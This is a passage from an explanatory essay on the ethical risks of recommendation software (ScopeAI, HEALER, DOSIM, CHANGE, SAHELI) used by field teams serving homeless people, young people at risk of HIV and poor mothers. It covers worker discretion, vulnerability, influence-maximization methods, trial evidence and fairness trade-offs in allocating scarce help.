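# Ethical risks when a software agent recommends actions to field teams working with vulnerable people

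## What does it mean for a software agent to recommend and a human team to act?

Charities, health services, police forces and aid agencies now use software to help decide whom their staff should visit, telephone or protect, and what the staff should do. The software recommends an action and a person carries it out. The people affected are often homeless, ill, poor or in danger from someone they live with. Much of the ethical difficulty comes from separating the recommendation from the action, because a worker may carry out a plan that nobody present made or can fully explain.

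In Los Angeles County encampments, an outreach worker without medical training may interview a patient using ScopeAI, a tablet program from the health company Akido. The program displays questions, transcribes the answers and chooses further questions based on them. LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?* describes a demonstration with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. The program suggested a diagnosis of chronic lung disease, a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler, all for a doctor elsewhere to approve or change. Other programs recommend whom to approach in the first place. *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* (Yadav, Chan and colleagues, 2016) presents HEALER, which recommends which homeless young people a shelter should invite to HIV prevention training.

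Yadav and colleagues call HEALER a software agent, which is a program that takes in information, works out what to do towards a set goal, and updates its plan as results come back. HEALER can act only by making recommendations, which are proposed actions that a person may accept, change or reject. The field team are the people who meet those affected and carry out the action, such as outreach workers, health workers, social workers or police officers. The deploying organisation is the charity, agency, company or public body that chooses to use the agent and sets its terms of use. The people affected are those the team acts on because of a recommendation and those the team passes over. For example, a teenager whom the agent leaves out of a training session will probably never learn that there was a choice to make. Some tools in this field calculate a risk score once and stop, so they do not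 fully meet the definition of an agent, but they raise many of the same questions.

The main uses in 2025 and 2026 fall in five areas. In street medicine, *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026) reported that the company was extending its program to 100 clinics as well as its field teams. In maternal health, the Indian charity ARMMAN has used an agent to choose which mothers its staff should call. In child protection, some American counties have scored reports of abuse to help staff decide which to investigate. The British Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) is mostly about clerical work, and the closest it comes to a recommendation is the search for gaps in a family's support. In partner violence cases, Spanish police use VioGén, which grades the risk to a victim and links the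 grade to a level of protection. In humanitarian aid, *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes a program that flags districts in Bangladesh where rainfall starts to resemble the pattern before past floods.

### Who knows what, and who controls what

The developer chooses the objective, which is the quantity the agent is built to maximize or minimize. For HEALER, it was the expected number of young people who would receive information about HIV. The developer also knows how the method works and where it did badly in testing, but may never have met anyone in the shelter.

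The deploying organisation decides where to use the agent and how freely staff may depart from its recommendations, and it may also supply some of the numbers the agent uses. HEALER's designers asked shelter officials to estimate how likely each young person was to pass information on to each friend, and to help set the cut-off for including friendships that the program had only inferred. So a recommendation that seems to come entirely from the software may rest partly on a staff member's hunch.

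A supervisor usually has the authority to change a recommendation, and sometimes has expertise that the field worker lacks. In street medicine, the supervisor is a licensed clinician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*, one clinician can oversee a team of assistants and receives a full report with a log of justifications. The clinician therefore often judges a document about a patient whom someone else met.

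The field worker can see where the patient sleeps and whether they seem frightened, and controls the tone and pace of the encounter and whether to ask an awkward question at all. But the worker may know very little about why the agent proposed that question. The person affected knows their own life best but has the least control, though they can decline. Yadav and colleagues expected some young people to refuse to attend and built HEALER to cope with refusals.

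One organisation can fill several of these positions. Akido is both developer and deploying organisation, because it develops ScopeAI and also runs clinics and street teams. LAist reports a partnership in San Francisco between Akido and Five Keys, which runs the homeless shelters where the program was to go, so a resident there would depend on both organisations. Some jobs may have no one assigned to them. Utkar, who writes for Omdena, a company that works on such projects, says that questions about who maintains the data and retrains the models often come up only after the initial development is over.

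A field worker is well placed to notice that a recommendation makes no sense for a particular person, but will struggle to find out where it came from. The developer could trace its source, but will not hear about the problem unless someone reports it.

### Scores, lists and plans

A score gives a single case a number or grade, such as a district's flood risk. A ranked list puts cases in order, and teams work down it until the help runs out. Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme works roughly this way. PBS SoCal's *Los Angeles County Is Testing AI's Ability to Prevent Homelessness* describes officials predicting which residents are most likely to lose their housing, then offering them help with rent, utility bills or car payments.

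A plan over several steps goes further, because it covers whom to approach, in what order, and what to do next depending on the results of earlier steps. HEALER produces plans of this kind. After each training session, the shelter's staff report what happened, including any friendships they have learned about, and the program recalculates whom to invite to the next.

Plans narrow a worker's choices more than scores do, partly because they specify more. A social worker who sees a high score knows that a case is worrying but still has to decide whether to visit today, ring first or ask a colleague who knows the family. A plan already specifies what to do, so the worker usually only decides whether to accept it.

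The other reason is that a worker can check a score against what they know of the person, but a single step in a plan may make sense only alongside the other steps. Suppose HEALER passes over the most popular young person in the shelter. That could be a mistake, or it could be right because that person's friends largely overlap with the friends of somebody who has already had the training. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simply inviting the best-connected people performs poorly for this reason. A worker can't easily tell from the list of names whether HEALER's choice is a mistake, and can't compare the alternatives by hand. The researchers were preparing to register 100 young people at a shelter that could manage groups of three or four, which gives 3,921,225 possible groups of four for the first session alone.

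Replanning gives the human team some freedom to depart from the software's recommendations. If HEALER's officials ignore one, the program works out the best way to continue from what they did instead. But its objective is still to reach the largest number of people, so it does not help a worker who thinks the most isolated young people should come first, even if those young people will tell nobody else.

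An organisation can make a score as binding as a plan by attaching a compulsory response to it. If an officer must take a fixed set of measures whenever the grade is "high", the officer has little left to decide. The organisation's rules about an output can therefore matter as much as its form.

### The worker's discretion

How much discretion a recommendation takes from a worker depends on how much the worker had to begin with. Discretion is the room to decide a case on one's own judgement, such as whom to arrest, which pupil to suspend or whether to bend a rule. In the standard account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly, and argued that their individual decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually get. Discretion comes in degrees,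 and writing more rules does not reliably reduce it. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could not possibly follow more than the basic ones.

Lipsky thought that removing discretion from this kind of work would spoil it, for three reasons. First, some situations, such as a hostile encounter with the police, are too complicated for instructions to cover. Second, society wants its officials to respond to the particular person, with compassion where the circumstances call for it. Third, discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

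Discretion can also do harm. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff were to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and an applicant who refused went back to the bottom of the waiting list. The rule was in effect a small allocation algorithm, and as written it left no room for favouritism. Lipsky recounts that employees nevertheless stretched the exceptions, told the applicants they preferred how to qualify as emergencies, and mislaid files, while project managers failed to report vacancies. They were concerned above all for their traditional clientele, elderly poor white people in the better projects. The case is a reason to doubt both that workers' judgement will protect against bad software and that staff will follow instructions from above as written.

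Lipsky wrote about public employees, and many field teams now work for charities or companies. The account still fits them reasonably well, since they too face more need than they can meet and have to decide on the spot. Software changes the stage at which workers are constrained. The Boston rule applied at the end, to the offer of a flat, while ScopeAI proposes the questions as well as the treatment, so it affects what the worker finds out before making any decision.

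### What makes someone vulnerable

Vulnerable people here are those who are more likely than most to be harmed or wronged, and less able to refuse, complain or recover. The definition is narrow because almost everyone is vulnerable to something.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin explained vulnerability as a relation between people. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, describe his view that a person is vulnerable to particular others, with respect to particular threats to their interests. On this view, the more your choices can affect my interests, the greater your responsibility to protect them. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin (1985) argued that this dependence creates our special duties to family, friends and clients, whether or not we promised anything. By this argument, a developer whose choices help determine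 a homeless patient's treatment has duties to that patient, even if the developer has made no commitment to the patient and will never meet them.

Rogers and colleagues make two objections to Goodin's theory that apply to field teams. They first reject his claim that it makes no difference how the dependence came about. This objection seems right, because an organisation that closes a clinic and then sends a worker with a tablet owes its former patients more of an explanation than a newcomer would. They also object that a duty to protect people gives little guidance on respecting their own decisions, and can lead to managing them for their own good.

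Florencia Luna, a bioethicist, objected to treating vulnerability as a label for a whole group. In Luna's example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, being a woman does not in itself make someone vulnerable, but a woman becomes vulnerable in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read. Luna calls these sources of vulnerability layers. People can acquire and lose them one at a time, as *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains, and they can overlap. A layer may also lie dormant until certain conditions, which *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* calls triggers, activate it.

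A label is much easier to record in a database than a layer. "Homeless: yes" fits in a column, but if someone has just lost their phone, and with it their only way of hearing from a clinic, that probably appears nowhere until a worker writes it down. Help can also add a layer of vulnerability. Rogers and colleagues use the term pathogenic vulnerability for cases where a response to vulnerability makes it worse or creates a new kind. They give the example of the Australian government's emergency intervention in the Northern Territory, whose stated aim was to protect Aboriginal children and which, in their view, produced new vulnerabilities in the communities it targeted.

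### What sets this situation apart

Many professionals, including radiologists and loan officers, now take advice from software. The position of a field team working with vulnerable people differs from theirs in four ways.

The agent never meets the person it makes recommendations about. Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, described a patient with scabies in a CalMatters report republished by LAist. The usual prescription is a shampoo or body wash, but this patient had no shower. Feldman chose tablets instead, which need a second dose a week later. He then had to decide whether to hand over both doses and risk theft or loss, send the patient to a pharmacy, or try to find them again. Feldman doubts that a program would ask about the shower, or that a doctor who had not seen the patient's surroundings could make the decision well. His objection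 is a strong one, although an outreach worker on the spot can see that there is no shower. Whether that observation gets into the plan depends on which questions the agent proposes and how free the worker is to add to them.

The worker's presence makes patients more likely to trust the plan. Steve Good, who runs Five Keys, hopes outreach workers using ScopeAI will have time to form a bond with patients that a hurried doctor could not. Some of the women Akido's partners serve came out of jail or prison with no trust in the medical system. If they accept a treatment because they like the worker, their trust in the worker is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the recommendation is good, and the worker may be unable to judge that either.

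Errors affect people with few ways to complain. Feldman points out that a homeless patient who reacts badly to a drug probably has no easy way to contact the doctor or get a follow-up appointment. Lipsky, writing decades before this software existed, observed that poor clients cannot go elsewhere, and that those who press their rights risk antagonising the staff they depend on or getting a name as troublemakers. An organisation that judges its agent by the number of complaints may therefore receive few even when the agent makes many mistakes.

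Finally, the alternative is often no service at all. In a University of California, San Francisco survey cited by LAist, nearly a quarter of homeless Californians had been unable to get medical care they needed in the previous six months, and only 39% had a primary care provider. Supporters of these programs rely heavily on this point, and they are right that it is unfair to compare a tablet with an attentive doctor where no doctor was available. Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a health foundation's investment fund, adds that if providers for the poor don't use AI, the benefits will go to wealthy communities. Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, object that nobody should test AI on patients who are homeless or have low incomes.

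Even if the service is better than no care, there may have been other options, such as spending the same money on another nurse. Patients who have no other source of care also have more to lose by refusing, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the service is good. If Goodin is right that duties grow with dependence, an organisation that offers the only care available has more reason to check its agent's recommendations than one whose patients could go elsewhere.

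## How does such an agent make its plan, and did the plan work when tried?

The first step in checking a recommendation is to learn how the agent produced it. HEALER is a useful example because its developers published the method, tested it with homeless young people in Los Angeles and later worked on two successors, DOSIM and CHANGE. All three programs choose young people for a centre to train as peer leaders, who then talk to their friends about condoms and HIV tests. DOSIM (2017) handles missing information better than HEALER, and the team reported a trial of CHANGE in 2020 and 2021.

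Centres use peer leaders partly because many homeless young people distrust adults, and partly because staff can train only a few at a time. Centres usually choose the most popular people, but the developers thought a program could choose better.

### Choosing a few people to reach many

Computer scientists call this problem influence maximization. Let S be the group chosen, k the number of people the centre can afford to train, and f(S) the number of people expected to have the information at the end. The program has to find

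max f(S), with |S| ≤ k

which means the group of at most k people with the largest f(S). In the standard model, which Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV*, adopted for CHANGE, anyone who has the information passes it to each friend with some fixed probability. Whether a particular friend hears is partly luck, so f(S) is an average.

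Suppose a centre can train two people. A knows B, C, D and E. F knows B, C and D. G knows only H and I. Each trained person talks to their friends once, and each conversation has a 0.5 chance of passing the information on.

A and F are the most popular pair. If the centre trains them, both have the information for certain, which makes 2 people. B, C and D could each hear it from either A or F, and the chance that at least one of them passes it on is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so those three add 2.25. E can hear it only from A and adds 0.5. The expected total is 4.75 people. If the centre trains A and G instead, those two again count as 2, A's four friends add 2 and G's two friends add 1, so the expected total is 5.0.

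The better plan leaves out F, the second most popular person in the network. A worker might correctly object that F knows far more people than G, but the pair with G is still better, by only a quarter of a person. Because f(S) counts everyone alike, it takes no account of fairness between groups in the network.

### How HEALER builds a plan

HEALER's design starts with a Facebook application. Young people at the shelter register, and the program links any two who are friends on Facebook. Yadav and colleagues treated these links as certain. The application misses friendships that exist only in real life, so the program estimates how likely each missing friendship is and keeps the likelier ones as uncertain links. A value of 0.75 on the uncertain link from A to B means a 75% chance that A counts B as a friend.

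Each link also has a probability, here 0.5, that someone who has the information will tell that friend in a given period. HEALER's model allows repeated attempts, while the standard model allows only one. B's chance of hearing from A is therefore 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%, in the first period and about 56% by the end of the second.

HEALER replans between training sessions in what its designers call a sense-reason-act cycle. The program compares plans covering all the remaining sessions (reason), gives staff a list of names for the next one (act), and updates the network with what participants tell staff about their friends (sense). It marks an uncertain link as certain if a young person confirms it and removes the link if they rule it out. The program gets no reports of who heard the message from a friend between sessions, so it can only estimate who did.

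HEALER's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the planner sees only part of the situation. Such problems quickly become enormous. With 150 young people and six places, there are about 14 billion possible groups for a single session, so HEALER takes shortcuts. It divides the network into as many clusters as there are places, keeping friendships between clusters to a minimum. Within each cluster, it generates many possible versions of the real network by deciding at random whether each uncertain link exists, according to that link's probability. For each version, it runs about a thousand simulations of how far the message would spread from different choices of people, filling the later sessions with random names. It then averages the results and recommends the best-scoring person from each cluster.

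The agent can therefore put a young person on the list because of random draws about friendships that may not exist. This gives a worker little basis for explaining the choice to that person, or to someone else who was hoping for the place.

The shortcuts don't guarantee a plan close to the best one. Yadav and colleagues also proved that missing information limits any method, however much computing power it has. In a group of 100 young people where one would tell all the others and the rest would tell no one, a program that can't distinguish between them beforehand has a one in a hundred chance of picking the right person. It would reach 1.99 people on average, whereas with full knowledge it would reach 100. Real networks are less extreme, but the proof shows why the quality of the friendship data matters so much.

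HEALER's designers tested how well its plan works when staff depart from it by simulating ten sessions of four people and replacing some of the recommended groups with random ones. After two replacements, the plan still reached about 100 people beyond those trained, and the designers called the program highly tolerant of deviations. But real absences aren't random, and the people who miss sessions may be those with the most chaotic lives, whose friends are also hard to reach any other way. A worker who has a good reason to swap one name on the list is unlikely to do much damage, at least by the program's own measure, since replacing two of the ten groups at random did little.

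### When nobody knows how often friends pass things on

HEALER needs an estimate of the chance that one person passes information to another, which nobody had measured. Yadav (2018) reports in *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* that service providers guessed about 0.5. For HEALER's first pilot, the researchers assumed that the true value lay between 0.4 and 0.8 and used the midpoint, 0.6. In simulation, the spread of information varied by about 12% across that range, so a wrong guess within it would probably have done limited harm.

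DOSIM uses a range of values, rather than a single figure, for the chance that one person passes information to another. It looks for a plan that does nearly as well as possible wherever in that range the true value lies. Its designers set this up as a game against an imaginary opponent who always picks the value that harms the plan most.

CHANGE applies the same idea to almost total ignorance, with values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Let U be the set of passing chances under consideration, f_p(S) the expected reach of group S when the chance is p, and OPT_p the best reach that any group of k people could achieve at that chance. One way to write the aim is

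max over S of [ min over p in U of f_p(S) / OPT_p ], with |S| ≤ k

For each group, the program finds the worst result relative to the best possible, and picks the group for which this result is least bad. The small network above shows why this can matter.

| Passing chance | People reached by A and F | People reached by A and G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.87 | 7.40 |

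The popular pair, A and F, is the better choice when the passing chance is below one in three, because most attempts fail, so overlapping friendships waste little and F has more friends to try. But if the true chance is 0.9, a centre that trains A and F reaches only 79% of the people it could have. Training A and G achieves at least 97% of the best result in every row, so a robust program chooses that pair.

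This protects the plan against a wrong value for one number, but not against wrong basic assumptions about how information spreads, for instance if A talks to E about most things but never about sex.

### The pilots

Starting in spring 2016, the team ran three pilots with 173 young people at two Los Angeles service providers. The team used HEALER to choose the peer leaders in one pilot, DOSIM in another, and a simple count of friendships in the third. A month after the training ended, researchers asked the young people whether anyone in the study had talked to them about HIV prevention.

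Yadav, Wilder and colleagues report in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization* that the message had reached about 70% of the untrained young people in the HEALER and DOSIM groups, against 27% in the popularity group. Among those who had heard it and had not recently taken an HIV test, 37% in the HEALER group, 25% in the DOSIM group and none in the popularity group then took one. The researchers give the same explanation as the worked example. In the popularity group, 21% of all friendships connected two peer leaders, who both already had the information, compared with 8% in the HEALER group and 4% in the DOSIM group.

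These differences are big, but each method was tried with just one group of about 60 people. In the popularity group, 55 young people joined and 65% of them returned for the survey, so the 27% is at most about ten people. The zero describes an even smaller group, those among the ten who had not recently taken a test.

Yadav tried to rule out luck by replaying the pilots in simulation. With the chance of passing on the message set at 0.6, the model came within about 10% of the real results for HEALER and for popularity. For DOSIM, it predicted that the message would reach about 40% of people, when it had reached 70%. Yadav attributed the difference to outside factors and pointed out that even 40% would have beaten popularity. But if outside factors can add 30 percentage points in one group, they could also account for much of the 43-point gap between the software and popularity. Yadav's better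 evidence is a simulation of all three methods on the popularity group's network, where HEALER did 53% better than popularity and DOSIM 76% better. The strength of this evidence depends on the model's accuracy.

### What the field corrected

The team had expected to get its friendship data easily from Facebook, but online links turned out to be a poor proxy for real ties. For the later trial, staff interviewed participants in person, asking "Who are your friends at this agency?" and noting up to ten names. Other sources have their own biases. *Influence maximization on temporal networks* (2023), a review of the field, reproduces four maps of a network of homeless young people and reports that its shape varies greatly depending on whether the data come from the young people themselves, researchers' observations, or shelter staff. An agent may well recommend different people depending on which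 map it uses.

The researchers also did not use the method for guessing missing friendships in the pilots, because nobody had tested it on homeless young people. Instead, they assumed that any two young people with no observed friendship had a 1% chance of being friends.

Interviews are slow and expensive, and CHANGE needs them from only about one young person in five. It picks someone at random to be interviewed, then picks one of that person's friends at random, and repeats. People named as friends tend to have more friends than average, so these interviews should reveal a good deal of the network. Needing fewer interviews is an advantage over counting friendships, which requires data on everyone, even if the two methods work equally well.

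Unexpectedly, about half of the young people invited to train as peer leaders did not come. Yadav mentions that some might have been in jail and others might have found temporary accommodation. Rice and colleagues add transport, clashing appointments and distrust of researchers. In a later feasibility test of another program, 14 of 18 invitations were unsuccessful. Inviting extra people to make up for absences is difficult because the team thought it unethical to invite young people and then turn some away if too many accepted.

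In the pilots, HEALER handled an absence by marking the missing person as unavailable and calculating a new plan. DOSIM produced a list of alternates for each peer leader in advance, choosing the person who would add most if that leader was absent, given that the others might be absent too. The list is much easier to use in a busy drop-in centre, because a worker can go down it without returning to the program. CHANGE assumes that each invited person has a 0.5 chance of attending, and chooses each new batch based on who has already attended. But it gives everyone the same 0.5, even though a worker may know that one young person never misses an appointment and that another has just left town.

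### The trial

Between September 2016 and October 2018, Rice and colleagues recruited 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres in Los Angeles. Each centre went through three phases, with recruitment six months apart so that enough new clients would arrive in between. In one phase CHANGE chose the peer leaders, in another the most popular young people served as peer leaders, and in another the researchers only observed. This made nine deployments, each in a separate network, and six of them had peer leaders. The team did not randomise individuals, because a young person assigned to receive nothing could easily hear the message from a friend.

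In the two arms with peer leaders, the researchers aimed to train a fifth of each network. The training took about four hours and covered sexual health, HIV prevention, communication and leadership. Half-hour check-ins followed for seven weeks. Peer leaders received $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in.

The main result concerns anal sex without a condom in the previous month. In the team's first account of the trial, in 2020, the odds ratio for the CHANGE arm was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98), meaning that the odds of this behaviour fell over time relative to the observation arm. The interval just excludes 1, which would mean no difference. The journal version by Rice and colleagues separates trained peer leaders from everyone else and gives nearly the same figure, 0.67 (0.46 to 0.95), which suggests that the change went beyond the people who were trained. The result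 for vaginal sex without a condom was weaker, at 0.75 (0.55 to 1.03), and could be due to chance.

In the 2020 account, the odds ratio for anal sex in the popularity arm was 0.80, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.17. The ratio for CHANGE, 0.69, is well within that interval, so popularity could have worked exactly as well as CHANGE and still produced this result. Each ratio compares one arm with observation only, and neither compares the two selection methods with each other. The ratios therefore don't show that CHANGE worked and popularity didn't, a conclusion Rice and colleagues come close to when they infer that the algorithm does a better job of selecting peer leaders.

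Dividing 0.69 by 0.80 gives 0.86, a rough estimate of how the two methods compare. If the two figures were independent, the interval around this estimate would run from about 0.5 to 1.4. They share an observation arm, which narrows the interval somewhat, but not nearly enough to exclude 1, so CHANGE might be a good deal better than popularity, about the same, or a little worse.

Rice and colleagues report one direct comparison between the CHANGE and popularity arms, which they made after the main analysis. From the start of the study to the one-month survey, the behaviour fell more in the CHANGE arm, with an odds ratio of 0.43 (0.19 to 0.97), but the interval is wide.

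| Condomless anal sex in the past month | At the start | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer leaders chosen by CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Most popular as peer leaders | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Observation only | 22% | 21% | 24% |

By three months, the rate had fallen by nine percentage points in both arms with peer leaders. Any difference between them was in how soon the fall came. Rice and colleagues argue that speed matters because many of these young people will have left the centre before a three-month programme ends, and earlier protection means fewer infections. This argument is sensible and is the best case for CHANGE on this evidence, but it is a smaller claim than saying that the algorithm works and choosing leaders by popularity doesn't.

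Other outcomes were less encouraging. The peer leaders were supposed to promote regular HIV testing, but testing did not improve in the CHANGE arm relative to the observation arm. The odds ratio was 0.73 (0.52 to 1.03), which leans toward less testing, and the striking difference seen in the pilots did not reappear. Peer leaders themselves became more likely to test and learned more about HIV, but the trial found no clear sign that the way the program chose them helped either change spread to their friends.

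Dropout makes all of these figures less certain. About 34% of participants missed the one-month survey and 42% missed the three-month one. People who missed both tended to know less about HIV at the start, use the centres less, and live outside shelters. They were also more likely to be in the popularity arm. If the people who dropped out were taking more risks than those who stayed, the surveys understate risky behaviour, by an amount that may differ between arms.

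The arms also differed from the start. In the popularity arm, 26% were sleeping on the street, compared with 40% in the CHANGE arm and 44% in the observation arm, and fewer were lesbian, gay, bisexual, queer or asexual. The analysis adjusted for these differences as far as the recorded data allowed. But each method had only three networks, and people in the same network influence one another (the intervention depends on this), so the 713 participants provide less evidence than 713 unconnected people would. Every outcome also relies on what young people reported about their sex lives to the researchers whose programme had been promoting condoms.

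The trial gives fair evidence that a programme using CHANGE reduced one risky behaviour for a few months, but much weaker evidence that the software was responsible rather than the training and weekly check-ins. The trial had no arm in which staff chose peer leaders on their own judgement, since the popularity arm also followed a formula. It therefore doesn't show whether an agent would choose better than an experienced worker who knows the young people.

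### What has become of this work

Rice and colleagues intended to put the algorithm online, free for any community agency, but expected agencies to need more help than that. Later interviews suggest that running the programme was a bigger obstacle than getting the software. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 researchers about projects of this kind for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, which HEALER's lead developer co-wrote. A researcher who had worked on choosing peer leaders among homeless youth told them that a social work research team had supplied all the labour and paid for it from its own funds. The drop-in centres would have liked the programme to continue, but they couldn't have provided it themselves at the time.

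The interview suggests that centres do not now run the agent as part of their ordinary work, though a charity could easily suppose they do because the paper's list of projects marks this one as "Deployed". The software is free to download, but choosing the names is a small part of the job. Someone still has to find the young people, train them, pay them and meet them every week.

Errors in the friendship data can spoil a plan, and one source of error is that two people may share the name a survey respondent gives for a friend. Srivastava, Shetty and Rice (2025) address this problem in *Peer Disambiguation in Self-Reported Surveys using Graph Attention Networks*. In a survey of about 250 active-duty military personnel, human coders were confident about only 184 of 275 friendship links. The researchers trained a program to settle the doubtful ones, and it agreed with the coders on 77% of the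 links where the named friend might not have been in the survey at all. They found that the repaired network improved predictions of suicide risk, and they say the methods also apply to their projects on substance use and violence among homeless youth. A recommendation to a worker may now depend on one program's guess about who somebody's friends are before another program decides whom to approach.

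Other researchers have worked on finding infections instead of spreading information. The World Health Organization recommends offering HIV tests to the contacts of people who have the virus or are at high risk of it. *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (2025) treats this as a planning problem on a network of sexual relationships, where the program scores a point for each infected person found and earlier finds count for more. *Policy-Embedded Graph Expansion* (2026) drops the assumption of a full network map, because collecting one costs too much. Instead, the map grows as people who take a test refer their contacts.

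Both programs replan as results come in, much as HEALER did, but the stakes for the individual are higher. A young person whom HEALER passed over missed a training session but might still hear the message from a friend. Someone low on a testing list may remain unaware that they have HIV, because they can find out only by being tested.

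## Who is left out when the agent decides where help goes?

When help is scarce, an agent that recommends some people passes over others. Who is passed over depends largely on the objective, which the developer sets before any worker sees a list. HEALER and CHANGE were both designed to inform as many young people as possible. That objective contains a moral judgement that every extra person reached has the same value, however badly off they are. As a result, people who are hard to reach tend to come last.

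### Three rules for sharing two places

Suppose a drop-in centre can train two peer leaders. Twenty of its young people know one another well, while five others keep to themselves and never talk to the twenty.

| Who gets the two places | Informed in the large group | Informed in the small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people from the large group | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 14 |
| One person from each group | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 13 |

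If the centre aims for the greatest total benefit, it trains two people from the large group. If it gives priority to the worst off, a rule researchers call maximin, it compares the lowest share in each plan. That share is 0% when both places go to the large group and 50% when each group gets one, so the centre trains one person from each. A rule of equal shares between groups leads to the same choice, because the gap between the groups falls from 70 percentage points to 10. Training one person from each group reaches one fewer person in total, because four fewer people in the large group hear the message and three more in the small group do.

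Equal shares and priority to the worst off can also conflict. Another plan, with less persuasive leaders, might inform 8 of the twenty and 2 of the five. This reaches 40% of each group, but both groups do worse than they would with one good leader each. Strict equality still favours this plan. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection, and it is a good reason not to make equality the only aim.

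Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, propose another rule, under which each group must do at least as well as it could by taking its proportional share of the places and using them on its own. The small group's share here is 0.4 of a place. Tsang and colleagues round up, which entitles the small group to one place, but the large group's 1.6 then becomes two and the centre would need three places. Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, round down in describing the same rule. The small group is then entitled to nothing, and the plan that reaches none of its members counts as fair. Rounding matters less when there are many places, but the rule is supposed to protect small groups.

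### Choosing how much inequality to accept

An organisation doesn't have to adopt one of these rules outright. Rahmattalabi and colleagues combine them in a formula with one adjustable number, α. If N is the size of a group and u is the share of the group that hears the message, the agent maximizes

the sum over all groups of N × u^α / α

At α = 1 this is simply total reach. As α falls, an extra person reached in a badly served group counts for more, and at very low values the agent in effect puts the worst-off group first. (At exactly zero, the formula uses the logarithm of u instead.)

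In the example, the agent recommends two people from the large group when α is above about 0.75, and one from each group when it is below. A worker who sees only the two names cannot tell that somebody chose α, or that a slightly different value would have changed the list.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker try several values of α and keep the largest one that leaves a tolerable gap between groups. This is sensible because it lets a charity's staff make the choice without following the mathematics. But somebody still has to decide what gap is tolerable, and the five isolated young people are unlikely to have a part in that decision.

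How the organisation defines the groups also matters. They might be based on race, a central worry in child-protection screening, or on sexual orientation, which a young person may not want to tell a shelter. A rule about group averages doesn't protect someone who is isolated within a well-connected group. Rahmattalabi and colleagues chose groups partly because equality between individuals is hard to achieve in a network, where some people have almost no connections through which a message could reach them.

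### What fairness costs

Tsang and colleagues tested the rules in simulations on four real friendship networks, each of 60 to 70 homeless young people. They allowed 15 peer leaders and gave each conversation a 0.1 chance of passing on the message. The ordinary maximizing method often neglected small groups. When the researchers divided the young people by sexual orientation, the method gave one minority group a place in only one run, and that group's expected share of the information was close to zero.

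The fairer plans reached only about 5% to 13% fewer people than the maximizing plan. Giving priority to the worst off reduced reach more than the proportional-share rule did. It can also waste places, because it may keep choosing leaders from a group with few friendships for very little gain. The proportional-share rule did almost as well for such groups and left more places for people who could spread the message further.

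Fairness can greatly reduce the number of people that training reaches. Suppose a centre has one training place, and each conversation has a 0.1 chance of success. One candidate has 100 friends. The only other people in the network are two who know only each other, and one of them is the sole member of a minority group. Training the popular candidate reaches 11 people on average. Under maximin, the place goes to one of the pair instead, and the average falls to 1.1. Tsang and colleagues proved that the ratio between these two averages can grow without limit.

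A case study of Sitka, a landslide-prone town in Alaska, falls between these extremes. Rahmattalabi and colleagues used interviews and voter lists to model a network of 5,940 residents in 16 groups, divided by age, politics and how settled they were in the town. The aim was to choose residents to teach others how to prepare for a landslide. Giving strict priority to the worst-off group reduced total reach by more than 40% in some versions. Adjusting α could cut the gap between the best and worst served groups from 26 percentage points to 4, but the loss of reach rose from 5% to 36%. Fairness also reduced reach more when there were fewer places, and a shortage of places is the usual reason for using such an agent.

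These results come from simulations and depend on the assumed networks and chances of success. Even so, the results for homeless young people make it hard to defend a plan that leaves a minority group with almost nothing. If a fairer plan reached 5% to 13% fewer people overall, most charities would probably want to know they could choose it. HEALER and CHANGE didn't include that option, and recruitment for the CHANGE trial had finished before Tsang and colleagues published their results. If the fairer plan reached 40% fewer people, the choice would be much harder, because many more people would miss a warning that might save their lives.

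### Whom should the health worker call?

ARMMAN, the Indian maternal health charity, faces a similar choice every week. It sends pregnant women and new mothers one- to two-minute automated voice messages about their health and their baby's. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening and to sort out problems, but they have time to call only a few. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of work on SAHELI, the agent that recommends whom to call.

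SAHELI treats the task as a restless bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and a gambler with limited coins who must choose which arms to pull. Each woman is an arm and each call is a pull. The problem is "restless" because women's listening habits change from week to week even if nobody calls them.

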